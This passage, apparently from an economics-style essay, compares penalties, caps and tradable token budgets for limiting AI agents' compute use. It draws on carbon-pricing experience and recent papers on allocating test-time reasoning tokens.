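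An operator can also charge some agents and cap others. Weitzman's example is a fishery with a large lake, where the average cost of a catch is fairly flat, and a small pond, where the cost curve is steep. The best policy may be a quota for the lake and a price for the pond. Suppose two agents have value slopes of 0.5 and 2, with independent shocks of ±10 and d at 1. Capping the first and charging the second is 12.5 cents better than capping each separately, but a shared cap is 40 cents better than separate caps. The mixture is therefore mainly useful if the operator can't move tokens between the two agents, perhaps because they use different providers.

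### Finding a price for a batch of tasks

If the operator knows roughly what each task needs, it can find the price itself, and agents don't have to trade. Wan and colleagues, who found the S-shaped accuracy curves described earlier, built CLEAR to do this for a batch of questions. A small language model predicts from each question how many tokens an answer needs before it starts to be useful. CLEAR then tries a price per token and calculates the best length for every answer at that price. It raises the price if the total exceeds the budget and lowers it if tokens are left over. It repeats this up to 40 times, halving the range of possible prices each time.

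Sharing the budget helps most when tokens are scarce. Wan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on batches of 500 questions. With an average of 256 tokens per question, the model answered 3.0 percent of a balanced batch correctly under equal shares and 14.6 percent under CLEAR's allocation. On a mostly easy batch, accuracy rose from 9.0 to 33.0 percent. They describe the improvement as up to threefold, but accuracy more than tripled in both cases. With 2,048 tokens per question, CLEAR raised accuracy on the balanced batch only from 21.6 to 22.8 percent. On a 30-billion-parameter model, tested at budgets of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, the gain was at most 2.4 percentage points.

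Most of the improvement came from giving some questions no tokens. When Wan and colleagues kept every question and divided the budget in proportion to predicted need, accuracy on the balanced batch fell to 0.6 percent, because tokens the easy questions needed went to hard ones that still failed. A crude rule that dropped the harder half reached 11.0 percent. Accepting the questions with the shortest predicted answers until the budget ran out reached 14.2 percent, almost as much as CLEAR. An operator may therefore get most of the benefit without calculating an exact price.

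### Why a small price change can end a task

The earlier example of S-shaped value had a threshold of 10 thousand tokens and a peak at 30 thousand. The agent's best choice was to use either at least 20 thousand tokens or none, so a slightly higher price can make it drop a task entirely. Suppose value initially rises by 120 cents per thousand tokens past the threshold. At a price of 36 cents per thousand tokens, the agent's best choice is to use about 20,070 tokens, which produce $7.30 of value and cost $7.23. At 37 cents, any number of tokens would cost more than the value it produces, so the agent uses none.

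The price applies to the unproductive tokens before the threshold as well as the productive ones after it. At 20 thousand tokens, another thousand would still add 36 cents of value, so comparing marginal value with the price isn't enough. CLEAR therefore also checks whether an answer's total value exceeds its total cost, and gives the question no tokens if it doesn't.

A pricing error costs more when a task's value curve is S-shaped. Suppose tokens are worth 30 cents per thousand in other uses, but the operator charges 37 cents. The operator loses $1.32 by dropping the S-shaped task. On a task with a straight value curve and b at 2, the same error costs about 12 cents.

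There may also be no price at which the tasks use exactly the whole budget. Suppose four of these tasks share a budget of 60 thousand tokens. They use about 80 thousand at 36 cents and none at 37, so the operator has to pick three of the four in some other way. Wan and colleagues argue that exactly one price balances the budget, because the best length of an answer falls steadily as the price rises, but their argument overlooks the sudden drop to zero. The problem is more serious for a few large tasks than for a batch of hundreds of questions with different thresholds, where each drop is small compared with the total.

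In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar steps when they priced repeated attempts. Their system samples 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 answers to a question and takes a majority vote. To choose how many to sample, it first uses 48 stored answers per training question to find the best number at each price, then trains a small classifier to predict that number for new questions from simple features of the text.

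With a budget of two samples per question, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics from 49.1 to 54.1 percent, while using slightly fewer samples than equal shares. The largest relative gain that Zhai and colleagues report, 12.8 percent, comes from a less even comparison, in which their system used 2.58 samples per question and the equal allocation used only two of the three available.

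### LACONIC: a limit on average length

A model can also learn during training to share a budget across its answers. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to maximize correct answers while keeping the average answer within a token budget. Like CLAUSE, it adjusts the price of tokens during training, but it applies that price only to the tokens in an answer that exceed the budget. Liu and colleagues chose an average because olympiad problems need more tokens than simple arithmetic.

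With LACONIC and a budget of 2,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model used 52 percent fewer tokens across four mathematics benchmarks, and its average accuracy fell by only 0.78 points, to 50.28 percent. It averaged 3,976 tokens per answer on AIME, a difficult competition, and 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. L1-Exact, which trains models to meet a target length, averaged 4,138 tokens on AIME and 3,734 on MATH. It solved 22.0 percent of the AIME problems, compared with 34.8 percent for LACONIC. The methods differ in other ways too, but the comparison fits the prediction that similar limits for every task waste tokens on easy ones.

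LACONIC's price isn't quite the common price of a tradable cap, because it doesn't apply to answers within the budget. Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can reduce accuracy, but the limit is too loose to be much help here. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of about 4,000 during training, the limit allows a loss of about 50 percentage points. The experiments are better evidence that the loss is small.

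The budget is also not enforced after training. The model trained to average 2,000 tokens used 2,462 on the benchmarks, and one trained to average 1,000 used 1,643. As with CLAUSE, a firm limit still requires a cap.

### Can agents trade for themselves?

CLEAR depends on the operator's predictions of what each task needs. If the agents alone learn θ as they work, trading could reveal it, but language models may not trade well. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated a classic experiment in which each buyer and seller knows only its own limit price. Human traders in the original experiment came close to the price that balances supply and demand. Markets of language-model agents never fully reached it. Averaged over ten runs, they achieved between 36 and 91 percent of the possible gains from trade, depending on the round.

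The larger of two OpenAI models did worst, at 36 to 67 percent. Its agents kept improving their offers one cent at a time, and rounds ended before they made many profitable trades. The smaller model reached 91 percent in the last round. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size, and that more time might have allowed more trades.

In the fleet of ten agents, perfect trading is worth 22.5 cents and the penalty is worth 15, so a shared cap is better than the penalty only if the agents achieve more than two-thirds of the possible gains from trading. They would if they traded like the smaller model, but not if they traded like the larger one. An operator could avoid haggling by announcing a price, asking each agent how many tokens it wants, and adjusting the price until the total fits the cap. The operator would then depend on the agents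 to report their needs accurately.

That may require training. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, had agents buy a partly finished task, work on it and sell it to the next agent, so payment for the final result reached earlier agents through resale prices. Because language models misjudge their own chances of success and token costs, Gemp and colleagues trained a small separate network to bid for each agent. Markets with several similar agents completed tasks reliably at low cost. But when only one agent could bid at some step, it offered as little as possible, earlier agents couldn't recover their costs, and the market failed. A shared token budget could have the same weakness if one agent is the only buyer of spare tokens.

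A faulty agent can also use trading to take tokens from the others. Suppose nine agents have θ = 0, and the tenth is stuck in a loop and values tokens at 100 cents per thousand more than usual. It buys 500 tokens from each of the others and wastes all 4,500, which the others would have used to produce about $1.85 of value. Separate caps would have held it to 3,200 tokens. An operator can limit how much any one agent can buy, which contains a faulty agent and keeps most of the benefit of trading.

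### When harm depends on where the tokens go

The case for trading assumes that a token does the same harm whichever agent uses it. Roberton Williams (2002), in *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, found that fixed quantities can be better than tradable ones when units do different harm in different places. Trading keeps the total constant but may concentrate the harm.

Suppose each of the ten agents runs on its own machine, shared with other users, and marginal harm on that machine rises by e cents per thousand tokens. Compared with separate caps, trading now changes expected net benefit by

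22.5 × (1 − e/20) cents

Trading is better than separate caps only if e is below 20, the slope of each agent's own marginal value. If e is 40, separate caps are 22.5 cents better than trading and 25 cents better than a common penalty. When harm is purely local, the shared cap always ranks between separate caps and a common penalty, just as a cap pooled over two periods ranked in the middle when use in each period caused its own harm.

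Harm may also start at different levels for different agents. Suppose five agents work on live systems, where each thousand tokens does 54 cents of harm, and five work on test copies, where it does 18 cents. The best separate caps are 2,300 tokens for each agent in the first group and 4,100 for each in the second. Using these caps is 81 cents better than capping every agent at 3,200 tokens. A shared cap that treats all tokens alike is only 22.5 cents better than that uniform cap, because the agents on live systems can buy as many tokens as before.

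The operator can combine the two gains by counting each token on a live system as three tokens toward the shared cap. Agents on live systems then pay three times the price, which matches the greater harm they do, and this arrangement is $1.035 better than equal caps. The weights work because the operator knows how much harm tokens do in each place. They don't solve crowding on separate machines, where the right price rises with each machine's use.

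### Tradable allowances for AI companies

Governments could apply a tradable cap to AI companies, as some already do to carbon emissions. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose annual allowances for the power that companies use to run their models for customers. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding their allowances. Bornstein and Bedi leave out training because they fear that limiting it would harm research, whereas Calero's cap covers research computing. Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce emissions and help smaller companies, which could earn money by selling allowances if they were efficient.

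In their model, a company chooses the number of operations x to minimize x^(−k) + ax, where the first term is the model's error and a is the cost of an operation. If each operation also requires an allowance with price m, the company's best choice falls from

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to x = (k/(a + m))^(1/(k+1))

With k at 1 and an allowance price equal to the cost of computing, use falls by 29 percent. The number of free allowances doesn't affect the result, because a company that uses an allowance gives up the chance to sell it. Each operation therefore costs the same as under a penalty of m.

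This calculation treats the allowance price and each company's allocation as fixed, but the proposal would set each allocation by multiplying the company's computing output by a benchmark for power per operation and an adjustment factor. If every company doubled its computing, the government would issue twice as many allowances, so total power use would have no fixed limit. A company as efficient as the benchmark would receive one allowance for each one it used. It would have a reason to use less power per operation but little reason to perform fewer operations. Basing allocations on average output over two years, as the European Union does, would only delay the extra allowances a company gets for computing more.

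A kilowatt-hour of electricity also does more harm in some places than in others. Bornstein and Bedi themselves object that a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers would unfairly penalize those that use clean energy. Allowances that trade one for one have the same flaw. If a company that runs on hydropower sells allowances for a million kilowatt-hours to one whose electricity produces the US average of 0.81 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, total electricity use stays the same, but emissions rise by about 405 tons.

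The adjustment factor in the proposal could give more free allowances to companies that use clean energy. By Bornstein and Bedi's own result, this would make those companies richer without changing how much power anyone used at a given allowance price. Requiring more allowances for each unit of dirtier power would work better, as would limiting carbon dioxide directly, since a ton does the same harm to the climate wherever a company emits it. Other harms from computing have no such common unit. Translating a recipe and searching a hospital's software for security flaws can take the same number of operations, so both users would pay the same price in a market for computing power.

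## Combining a penalty with a cap

In a permit market, the regulator can limit the price as well as the total by selling extra permits when the price gets too high and buying permits back when it gets too low. The total then stays fixed in ordinary conditions but changes if it turns out to be badly wrong. An operator can similarly apply both a penalty and a cap to a single agent's run.

### Permits with a fee and a subsidy

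Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, proposed combining a penalty with a cap. The regulator issues a fixed number of tradable permits. A firm that emits more than its permits allow pays a fee for each extra unit, and a firm that emits less receives a smaller subsidy for each unused permit. The fee sets a ceiling on the permit price, because no firm would pay more than the fee for a permit, and the subsidy sets a floor, because no firm would sell one for less. Several carbon markets have since adopted such price limits.

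In the running example with d at 2, a penalty and a cap tie, each losing 12.5 cents per task. Suppose the operator allots the agent 32 thousand tokens, charges 41 cents for each thousand above that, and adds 31 cents to its score for each thousand left unused. On a task with θ = +10, another thousand tokens would be worth 46 cents at the allotment, so the agent pays the fee and continues to 34.5 thousand, which is exactly the right amount. On a task with θ = −10, the last tokens of the allotment are worth only 26 cents per thousand, so the agent stops at 29.5 thousand, which is also exactly right.

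The subsidy gives the agent the same incentive as a charge of 31 cents from the first token, so the scheme is in effect a two-step charge. The gap between the two prices depends on how steeply harm rises. If d is zero, both prices are 36 cents and the scheme is a flat penalty. If d is 8, the best prices are 28 and 44 cents. As d rises further, they approach 26 and 46 cents, where the agent has no reason to leave the allotment and the scheme works like a cap.

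With more than two possible values of θ, two prices only approximate the best result. For example, if θ is +5, the agent stays at 32 thousand tokens although 33.25 thousand would be better, a loss of about 3 cents. Each price should then equal the average marginal harm on the runs where it applies, and to calculate that average, the regulator has to know how often firms will reach each price. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information*, consider this requirement the scheme's main drawback and could find an exact formula only in special cases.

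### What a price ceiling is worth

A combined scheme includes a pure tax and a pure permit system as special cases, so the best version can't be worse than either. In Pizer's 1997 simulations of climate policy, it was only slightly better than the best tax. Marginal damage was so flat that the best combined design for 2010 was in practice a tax. It issued permits for 5 billion tons of carbon, well below likely emissions, and sold additional permits at $7 per ton.

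The price ceiling made a much larger difference when the cap was set at the wrong level. Pizer fixed the number of permits at 1990 emissions, about 8.5 billion tons, and varied the price at which the government would sell more.

| Price ceiling ($ per ton of carbon) | Expected net benefit ($ billions) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 181 |
| 20 | 272 |
| 50 | 146 |
| 100 | −287 |
| None | −3,359 |

A ceiling of $20 therefore improves on the pure cap by about $3.6 trillion. Most of this comes from relaxing a target that was far too strict for the model, since even without a ceiling, the best permit system gains $69 billion. The strict target with a $20 ceiling still beats that system by about $200 billion. A $100 ceiling cut the expected loss by more than 90 percent, even though the chance of selling extra permits in 2010 was barely one in four.

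These gains depend on the model's smooth damage curve. If harm jumps at a known point, letting users pay to exceed the cap may remove the protection it was meant to give.

### Kaplow and Shavell's objection

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, reject the comparison behind Weitzman's rule because it assumes a tax with one fixed rate even though marginal harm rises. If the rate can rise with marginal harm, they argue, a tax is better than a quantity limit whatever the slopes of the marginal cost and marginal harm curves.

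The proof compares a firm with an imaginary planner who knows the firm's costs. The planner would choose the emissions that minimize the cost of control plus expected harm. The firm minimizes the cost of control plus its tax bill. If the tax bill at each level of emissions equals the expected harm at that level, the two problems are identical, so the firm chooses the same emissions as the planner. A cap can't improve on this, because it is equivalent to one possible tax schedule, with a prohibitive rate above the limit.

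An agent facing such a charge maximizes V(q) − H(q), which is also what the operator wants to maximize. In the running example with d at 8, the charge for another thousand tokens would be 36 + 8(q − 32) cents. The agent would use 33 or 31 thousand tokens with no loss, compared with a loss of 5 cents under the best cap and 80 cents under the best flat penalty.

The argument also covers thresholds. Kaplow (2010), in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, notes that if the location of a tipping point is known, the tax rate should rise without limit there, which makes the tax a cap. If the location is uncertain, the best charge follows a smooth curve. On this view, a hard cap is the right limit only where harm jumps sharply at a known point.

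### How strong the replies are

Weitzman justified flat prices in 1974 as simple, familiar messages. Kaplow and Shavell answer that taxpayers already cope with an income tax whose rate rises, and can look up what they owe in a table. For a pollutant that accumulates, Kaplow suggests an even simpler scheme. The government publishes a schedule once, then reads each year's flat rate from it according to the current stock. An operator could likewise use a schedule to set a flat penalty for each run, based on how much residue earlier runs have left.

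Regulators use stepped charges, but Kennedy and colleagues observe that they rarely, if ever, adopt the more elaborate schemes in the literature, probably because those schemes are complex. Their simulation suggests that the resulting loss may be small. In 30,000 trials with two firms, a flat tax raised total social cost above the minimum by an average of 0.71 percent. A charge that rose with each firm's emissions reduced the excess to 0.30 percent, and the Roberts and Spence scheme reduced it to 0.21 percent. The worst cases differed more, with an excess of 12.2 percent under the flat tax, 2.7 percent under the rising charge and 5.0 percent under the Roberts and Spence scheme. Kennedy and colleagues think that regulators may prefer the rising charge, which needs no permit market and gives less variable results.

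Complexity is a weaker objection to combining a penalty with a cap when the user of the resource is an AI agent, because software can calculate the penalty after every call. Someone still has to choose the penalty schedule and notice when it is wrong.

The operator may also not know the harm curve. Kaplow and Shavell reply that the rising charge still needs less information than a flat penalty or a cap, since finding the best level for either of those requires knowing both the harm curve and the firm's costs. Even an inaccurate schedule can be an improvement. If d is 2 but the operator makes the charge rise three times as steeply as it should, or only a third as steeply, the expected loss is about 3 cents, compared with 12.5 cents under a flat penalty or a cap.

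Kaplow and Shavell's argument is weaker when harm varies with value. In the earlier example with a covariance of 60, a charge that followed the harm curve lost more than the cap did. They accept that correlation changes the best schedule, but think it is usually absent because the way a pollutant affects the body has little to do with the cost of filtering it. The example of the failing payment system suggests that this reasoning doesn't apply well to agents.

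A rising charge also works less well when it applies to many agents at once. If each agent pays more per token as its own use grows, the agents with the hardest tasks pay the highest price for their last tokens, even though every token adds equally to total harm. For the fleet of ten agents with d at 8, the best rising charge beats separate caps by 17.9 cents, compared with 15 cents for the flat penalty and 22.5 cents for a shared cap with perfect trading.

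Kaplow and Shavell recognize this problem and describe permits that solve it. Each permit has a usage fee equal to the marginal harm of the unit it covers. If marginal harm is 4 + q cents, the permit for the 20th thousand tokens has a fee of 24 cents and the permit for the 32nd has a fee of 36. When the agents together want 32 thousand tokens, the 20th permit sells for 12 cents and the 32nd for nothing, so every agent pays a total of 36 cents per thousand tokens. Total use adjusts to demand, and the price always equals marginal harm. In the fleet, these permits would add only half a cent to what the shared cap achieves, so a simple cap may be good enough.

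### A penalty of 36 cents and a cap of 35 thousand tokens

An operator can get much of the benefit of a rising charge from one penalty and one cap. Suppose marginal harm is 36 cents per thousand tokens up to 35 thousand and 136 cents beyond, perhaps because the agent then starts to take capacity from an urgent job. Marginal value is

36 − 2(q − 32) + θ

where θ is +30 on one task in four and −10 on the others, so it still averages zero.

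On the less rewarding tasks, marginal value falls to 36 cents at 27 thousand tokens, so 27 thousand is the best amount. On the rewarding tasks, marginal value is still 60 cents at 35 thousand tokens. The best amount there is 35 thousand, because 60 cents is more than the harm just before the jump and less than the harm just after it.

A flat penalty of 36 cents produces the right use on the less rewarding tasks, but it lets the agent use 47 thousand tokens on the more rewarding ones. The last 12 thousand of those tokens do $16.32 of harm and produce only $5.76 of value. The loss is $10.56 on one task in four, or $2.64 per task on average. To stop the agent at 35 thousand tokens, the operator has to raise the penalty to 60 cents, which cuts use on the less rewarding tasks to 15 thousand. The agent then gives up 12 thousand tokens whose value exceeded their harm by up to 24 cents per thousand.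 The loss is ½ × 12 × 24 = 144 cents on three tasks in four, or $1.08 per task on average. Averaged over all tasks, a penalty of 58 cents would reduce this loss by 17.25 cents but add a loss of 19.25 cents from the more rewarding ones, so 60 cents is the best flat penalty.

The best cap is 32 thousand tokens. Raising it slightly would cost 10 cents per thousand tokens on the less rewarding tasks, which are three in four, and gain 30 cents per thousand on the rewarding ones, so the expected effects cancel. On the less rewarding tasks, the cap allows 5 thousand tokens too many, which costs ½ × 5 × 10 = 25 cents. On the rewarding tasks, it cuts off 3 thousand tokens whose value exceeds their harm by an average of 27 cents per thousand, which costs 81 cents. The expected loss is ¾ × 25 + ¼ × 81 = 39 cents.

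| Limit | Use, in thousands (θ = +30 / −10) | Expected loss (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 60 cents | 35 / 15 | 108 |
| Cap of 32 thousand | 32 / 32 | 39 |
| Penalty of 36 cents and cap of 35 thousand | 35 / 27 | 0 |

With both limits, the penalty stops the agent at 27 thousand tokens on the less rewarding tasks, and the cap stops it at 35 thousand on the others, so each limit has to suit only one kind of task. Calero's proposal similarly combines a tax with a cap. It would tax AI companies' research computing up to a hard cap.

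A charge that follows the harm curve, at 36 cents per thousand tokens up to 35 thousand and 136 cents per thousand beyond that, would also lose nothing. It would do better than the cap only if θ could exceed +106. On a task with θ = +130, the agent should use 47 thousand tokens, and the cap would lose $1.44. If such tasks are very rare, the operator loses little by using the cap.

A second charge that is too low causes a larger loss. If the operator sold tokens beyond 35 thousand for 50 cents per thousand, the agent would use 40 thousand on each rewarding task, and the expected loss would be $1.01 per task.

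### Warnings and hard stops in agent software

Some agent software already applies a milder control before a hard stop. Microsoft's TokenOps tracks total spending on model calls in a run. At about 80 percent of the budget, it switches the agent to a cheaper model and instructs it to answer from what it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, the software shortens the permitted output or stops the run. Once spending reaches the budget, the software blocks all calls until an operator resumes the run. The milder step comes first because stopping a legitimate run causes the kind of outage the operator wanted to avoid.

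In Microsoft's tests, these controls reduced the average cost of a run from 6.8 to 1.4 cents and raised the number of runs that succeeded within the budget from 18 to 26 out of 27. Microsoft compared them only with having no controls, so the tests don't show how much the milder step added to the hard stop. Microsoft also says that the system can't determine whether the spending produced a correct answer.

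The agent software documented on Docker's *Budget* page sends the early signal to the human operator instead. The operator can limit money, tokens or working time. A display turns amber well before the limit and red just short of it, and at the limit the run stops without offering to continue. Several agents can share one budget, so starting more agents doesn't raise the limit. Microsoft learned the need for a shared count from a bug that let two agents, each keeping its own count, spend a total of $4 under a $2 cap.

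Neither early step is a penalty, because the agent's objective deducts nothing for tokens used below the warning point. In the example, with a cap of 35 thousand tokens, a warning at 80 percent comes at 28 thousand. If the agent ignores it, the expected loss is 48 cents, the same as with that cap alone. If the agent finishes at once on every task, the loss is 55 cents, because it gives up 7 thousand valuable tokens on the rewarding ones. Both results are worse than a plain cap of 32 thousand. The warning helps only if the agent stops on the less rewarding tasks and continues on the others, which reduces the loss to less than one cent.

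To make that choice, an agent needs to know how much of its budget remains. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a framework in which the agent can check its use at any time and change its approach as it nears a limit. The paper borrows real-time computing's distinction between hard constraints, which end a run, and soft ones, which allow a poorer result. It also cites evidence that language models often exceed tight budgets stated only in their instructions, so a soft limit needs a hard one as a backup.

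### Setting each part

The penalty should equal the average marginal harm on runs that stop before the cap. Runs valuable enough to reach the cap don't affect the penalty, so the best penalty in the example falls from 60 cents to 36 when the operator adds a cap. A sensible first estimate of the penalty is the purchase price of the tokens plus the ordinary harm from delaying other users.

If the operator knows of a point where harm jumps, the cap should go there. If harm rises smoothly, the operator should raise the cap until another thousand tokens would add as much harm as value, on average, across the runs that reach it. The cap affects only those runs, so setting it from the average of all tasks will make it too low.

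The cap also needs some room for overshoot. Docker checks its limits between turns, so a run can exceed them by up to a full turn. If a turn is equally likely to add any amount from zero to 2,000 tokens, the best cap in the example falls from 35,000 tokens to 33,500. TokenOps needs less room because it checks the largest possible cost of a call beforehand. A spending limit also covers only what the software counts, and Docker doesn't count spending on models that have no listed price. An agent running on such a model could exceed any dollar cap unless the operator enters a price by hand.

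### Errors that remain

If the operator sets either the penalty or the cap wrong, the other limits the loss on some runs. Setting the penalty at 26 cents instead of 36 would lose $4.14 per task without the cap, but loses about 19 cents with it, because the cap prevents the extra use on rewarding tasks. Even with no penalty, the cap keeps the loss to 48 cents.

The penalty offers less protection against a loose cap, since the runs that reach the cap are the ones the penalty failed to stop.

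| Penalty (cents) | Cap (thousands) | Use, in thousands (θ = +30 / −10) | Expected loss (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 35 | 35 / 32 | 18.75 |
| 46 | 35 | 35 / 22 | 18.75 |
| 36 | 33 | 33 / 27 | 13 |
| 36 | 37 | 37 / 27 | 39 |
| 46 | 33 | 33 / 22 | 31.75 |
| 26 | 37 | 37 / 32 | 57.75 |

A cap 2 thousand tokens too loose costs three times as much as one 2 thousand too tight, so the operator should aim below the jump. Suppose the penalty is always wrong by 10 cents and the cap is equally likely to be 2 thousand tokens above or below its target. Aiming the combination's cap at 35 thousand then loses about 45 cents on average, slightly more than the 43 cents lost by a plain cap aimed at 32 thousand with the same error. Aiming at 33 thousand reduces the loss to about 33 cents, which makes the combination better than the plain cap again.

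Combining a penalty with a cap doesn't solve the problem of runaway loops. An agent that wrongly estimates θ at +30 will use all 35 thousand tokens, do $12.60 of harm and produce nothing. A plain cap of 32 thousand tokens would reduce the harm by $1.08. The combination is still better than the plain cap unless loops make up more than about 82 percent of the runs that appear to have θ = +30.

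## What carbon taxes and carbon markets have shown

For more than thirty years, governments have used taxes, tradable permits and mixtures of the two to limit carbon dioxide emissions. In *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026), the World Bank counts 87 such policies, which cover nearly 30 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and raised more than $107 billion in 2025. The average price has doubled in a decade to almost $21 per ton, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

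The prices below come from the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* and are as of about April 1, 2026. The World Bank warns that they aren't directly comparable, because the policies differ in what they cover and how they compensate polluters.

| Policy | Type and starting year | Price per ton | Share of local emissions | Limits on the permit price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Market, 2005 | $85 | 36% | None, but a reserve absorbs surplus permits |
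| California | Market, 2012 | $29 | 76% | Floor, reserve and ceiling |
| Northeastern US states | Market, 2009 | $26 | 14% | Floor and two reserves |
| Washington State | Market, 2023 | $65 | 71% | Floor, reserve and ceiling |
| Sweden | Tax, 1991 | $155 | 40% | – |
| British Columbia | Tax, 2008 | Ended April 2025 | – | – |
| Canada, fuel charge | Tax, 2019 | Ended April 2025 | – | – |

### Europe's surplus of permits

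The European Union's carbon market began in 2005 with caps that governments had set from companies' own forecasts. The first measured emissions, published in April 2006, were below the cap. The permit price, then about €30, halved within days. It was close to zero by the end of 2007 because companies couldn't save these permits for later years.

The financial crisis hit during the second round of caps. Emissions under the cap fell by 11.6 percent in 2009, which an official statement carried by Mondo Visione attributed to the recession and cheap natural gas, among other things. The number of new permits stayed the same, and companies could also use cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 there were about 2 billion surplus permits, more than a year's emissions. The European Commission noted in its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2014) that industry outside the power sector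 had received 895 million more free permits than it needed over five years. The price fell as low as €3 per ton, according to Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group.

Emissions stayed below the cap throughout, so in one sense the cap worked. But the Commission worried that a low price would lead companies to build plants that would keep polluting for decades.

An operator can make the same forecasting mistake. Suppose it sets the usual cap of 32 thousand tokens, with marginal harm at 4 + q cents, but this month's tasks are worth much less than expected and θ is −40. The agent stops at 30 thousand tokens on its own, so the cap has no effect. The best amount is now 18.7 thousand, and the loss is $1.93 per task. With a penalty of 36 cents based on the same forecast, the agent would stop at 12 thousand tokens and the loss would be 67 cents.

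A cap that is too high to limit use can still be better than a penalty if harm rises steeply. If d is 8 and there is no harm below 27.5 thousand tokens, the best amount is 28 thousand. The cap then loses only 20 cents, while the penalty loses $3.19 because it stops the agent far too early. The European surplus shows that forecasts can be badly wrong, but not that a tax would have been better.

### How the European Union repaired its cap

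The first repair changed only when permits were sold. The Commission proposed a delay in 2012 and later settled on delaying 900 million permits. The delay had a limited effect on prices, according to I4CE's *The EU ETS and the Market Stability Reserve* (2015). The Commission expected the surplus to return once it sold the delayed permits.

The lasting fix was the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019. If the surplus is above 833 million permits, the Commission sells fewer new ones and puts the withheld permits in the reserve. If the surplus falls below 400 million, it sells 100 million permits from the reserve. The Commission had considered adjusting supply when the permit price crossed a threshold, but it decided against this so that the market would remain a limit on quantity.

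The 2014 proposal would have left the total number of permits unchanged. But in 2018 lawmakers doubled the rate at which the reserve took in permits and decided to cancel most of those it held, starting in 2023. The permit price rose from about €5 in 2017 to about €25 in 2019, and briefly passed €100 in 2023. Tighter caps and expensive natural gas also contributed to the later increases.

The surplus is still large. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) puts it at 1.02 billion permits, down from 1.15 billion a year earlier. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026) also counts permits in the reserve and other official accounts, and reports a total equal to 1.7 times the emissions the market covered in 2025.

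The reserve is also slow. The surplus at the end of 2025 determines how many permits the Commission withholds between September 2026 and August 2027, up to twenty months later. An operator that keeps a record of each run can lower its cap the next day if its agents finish most runs well below the cap.

### A price spike in Southern California

A cap can also turn out too tight. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market, or RECLAIM, began in 1994 to limit nitrogen oxides, which cause smog, from several hundred factories and power plants around Los Angeles. For the first few years there were more permits than emissions, so permits were cheap. Many companies postponed buying pollution controls, even though they knew the cap would tighten every year.

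The cap began to bind just as California's electricity crisis made old local power plants run much harder. The average price of a one-ton permit rose from about $4,300 in 1999 to about $45,000 in 2000. Companies couldn't install controls in time, and they had no saved permits because RECLAIM didn't allow banking. In 2001 the regulator took the power plants out of the market and charged them $15,000 for each ton above their allocations, which worked like a price ceiling.

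For the agent, the equivalent is a month in which tasks are unexpectedly valuable. With θ at +40 and marginal harm at 4 + q cents, the cap of 32 thousand tokens stops the agent when another thousand tokens would add 76 cents of value and 36 cents of harm. The loss is $2.67 per task, compared with 67 cents under the penalty.

RECLAIM's early years, when its cap did not bind, suggest a further problem for an operator that tightens a cap in stages. The standing agent uses 50 thousand tokens without a limit, so lowering its cap from 70 to 50 thousand has no effect and does not reveal what a tighter cap would cost. The next cut, to 32 thousand, reduces the value of each task by $3.24. A small penalty from the start would have let the operator observe the agent's response before the cap began to bind.

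Neither RECLAIM nor the first European market allowed companies to save permits for later, and the price rose about tenfold in RECLAIM and fell to zero in the European market. In the later European market, saving kept the price above zero because companies expected to need their spare permits eventually. However, it also carried the surplus forward, and the Commission's calculation for 2025 still begins with 1.75 billion permits left over from 2008 to 2012.

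### Why permit prices settle at a floor or a ceiling

California avoided a price spike like RECLAIM's and a collapse like Europe's by limiting the price of its carbon permits. The floor began at $10 per ton in 2012 and rises each year by 5 percent plus inflation. When demand fell in 2016, partly because of a lawsuit against the program, one auction sold only about a tenth of the permits on offer. The price held because the state wouldn't sell the rest below the floor. Since 2021 the state has also offered extra permits at a ceiling price, which began at $65.

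The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a market for power plants in northeastern states, began with a cap that was much too high. By 2012 emissions were little more than half the cap, and permits sold at the minimum price of about $2. The states then cut the cap by 45 percent. They also created a reserve of extra permits to sell if prices rose too high, and later added a rule to withhold permits if prices fell too low.

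The first reserve holds a limited number of permits, so it slows a price increase but can't stop one. The current price is above the level at which the reserve opens. ICAP, an association of governments with carbon markets, reports in *Emissions Trading Worldwide* (2026) that the states will enlarge the reserve, raise the floor and tighten the cap from 2027. It also reports that Washington State has fixed its ceiling at $80 for the coming years.

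In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues (2019) explain why price floors and ceilings tend to determine the price in a carbon market. Using information from before California's market opened, they estimated how much the state might emit without a carbon price. The estimates varied with economic growth and with other policies, such as rules for cars and renewable power, and their range was much wider than the reduction any politically acceptable price could achieve. The supply of permits was therefore likely to be either so large that the price fell to the floor or so small that it rose to the ceiling.

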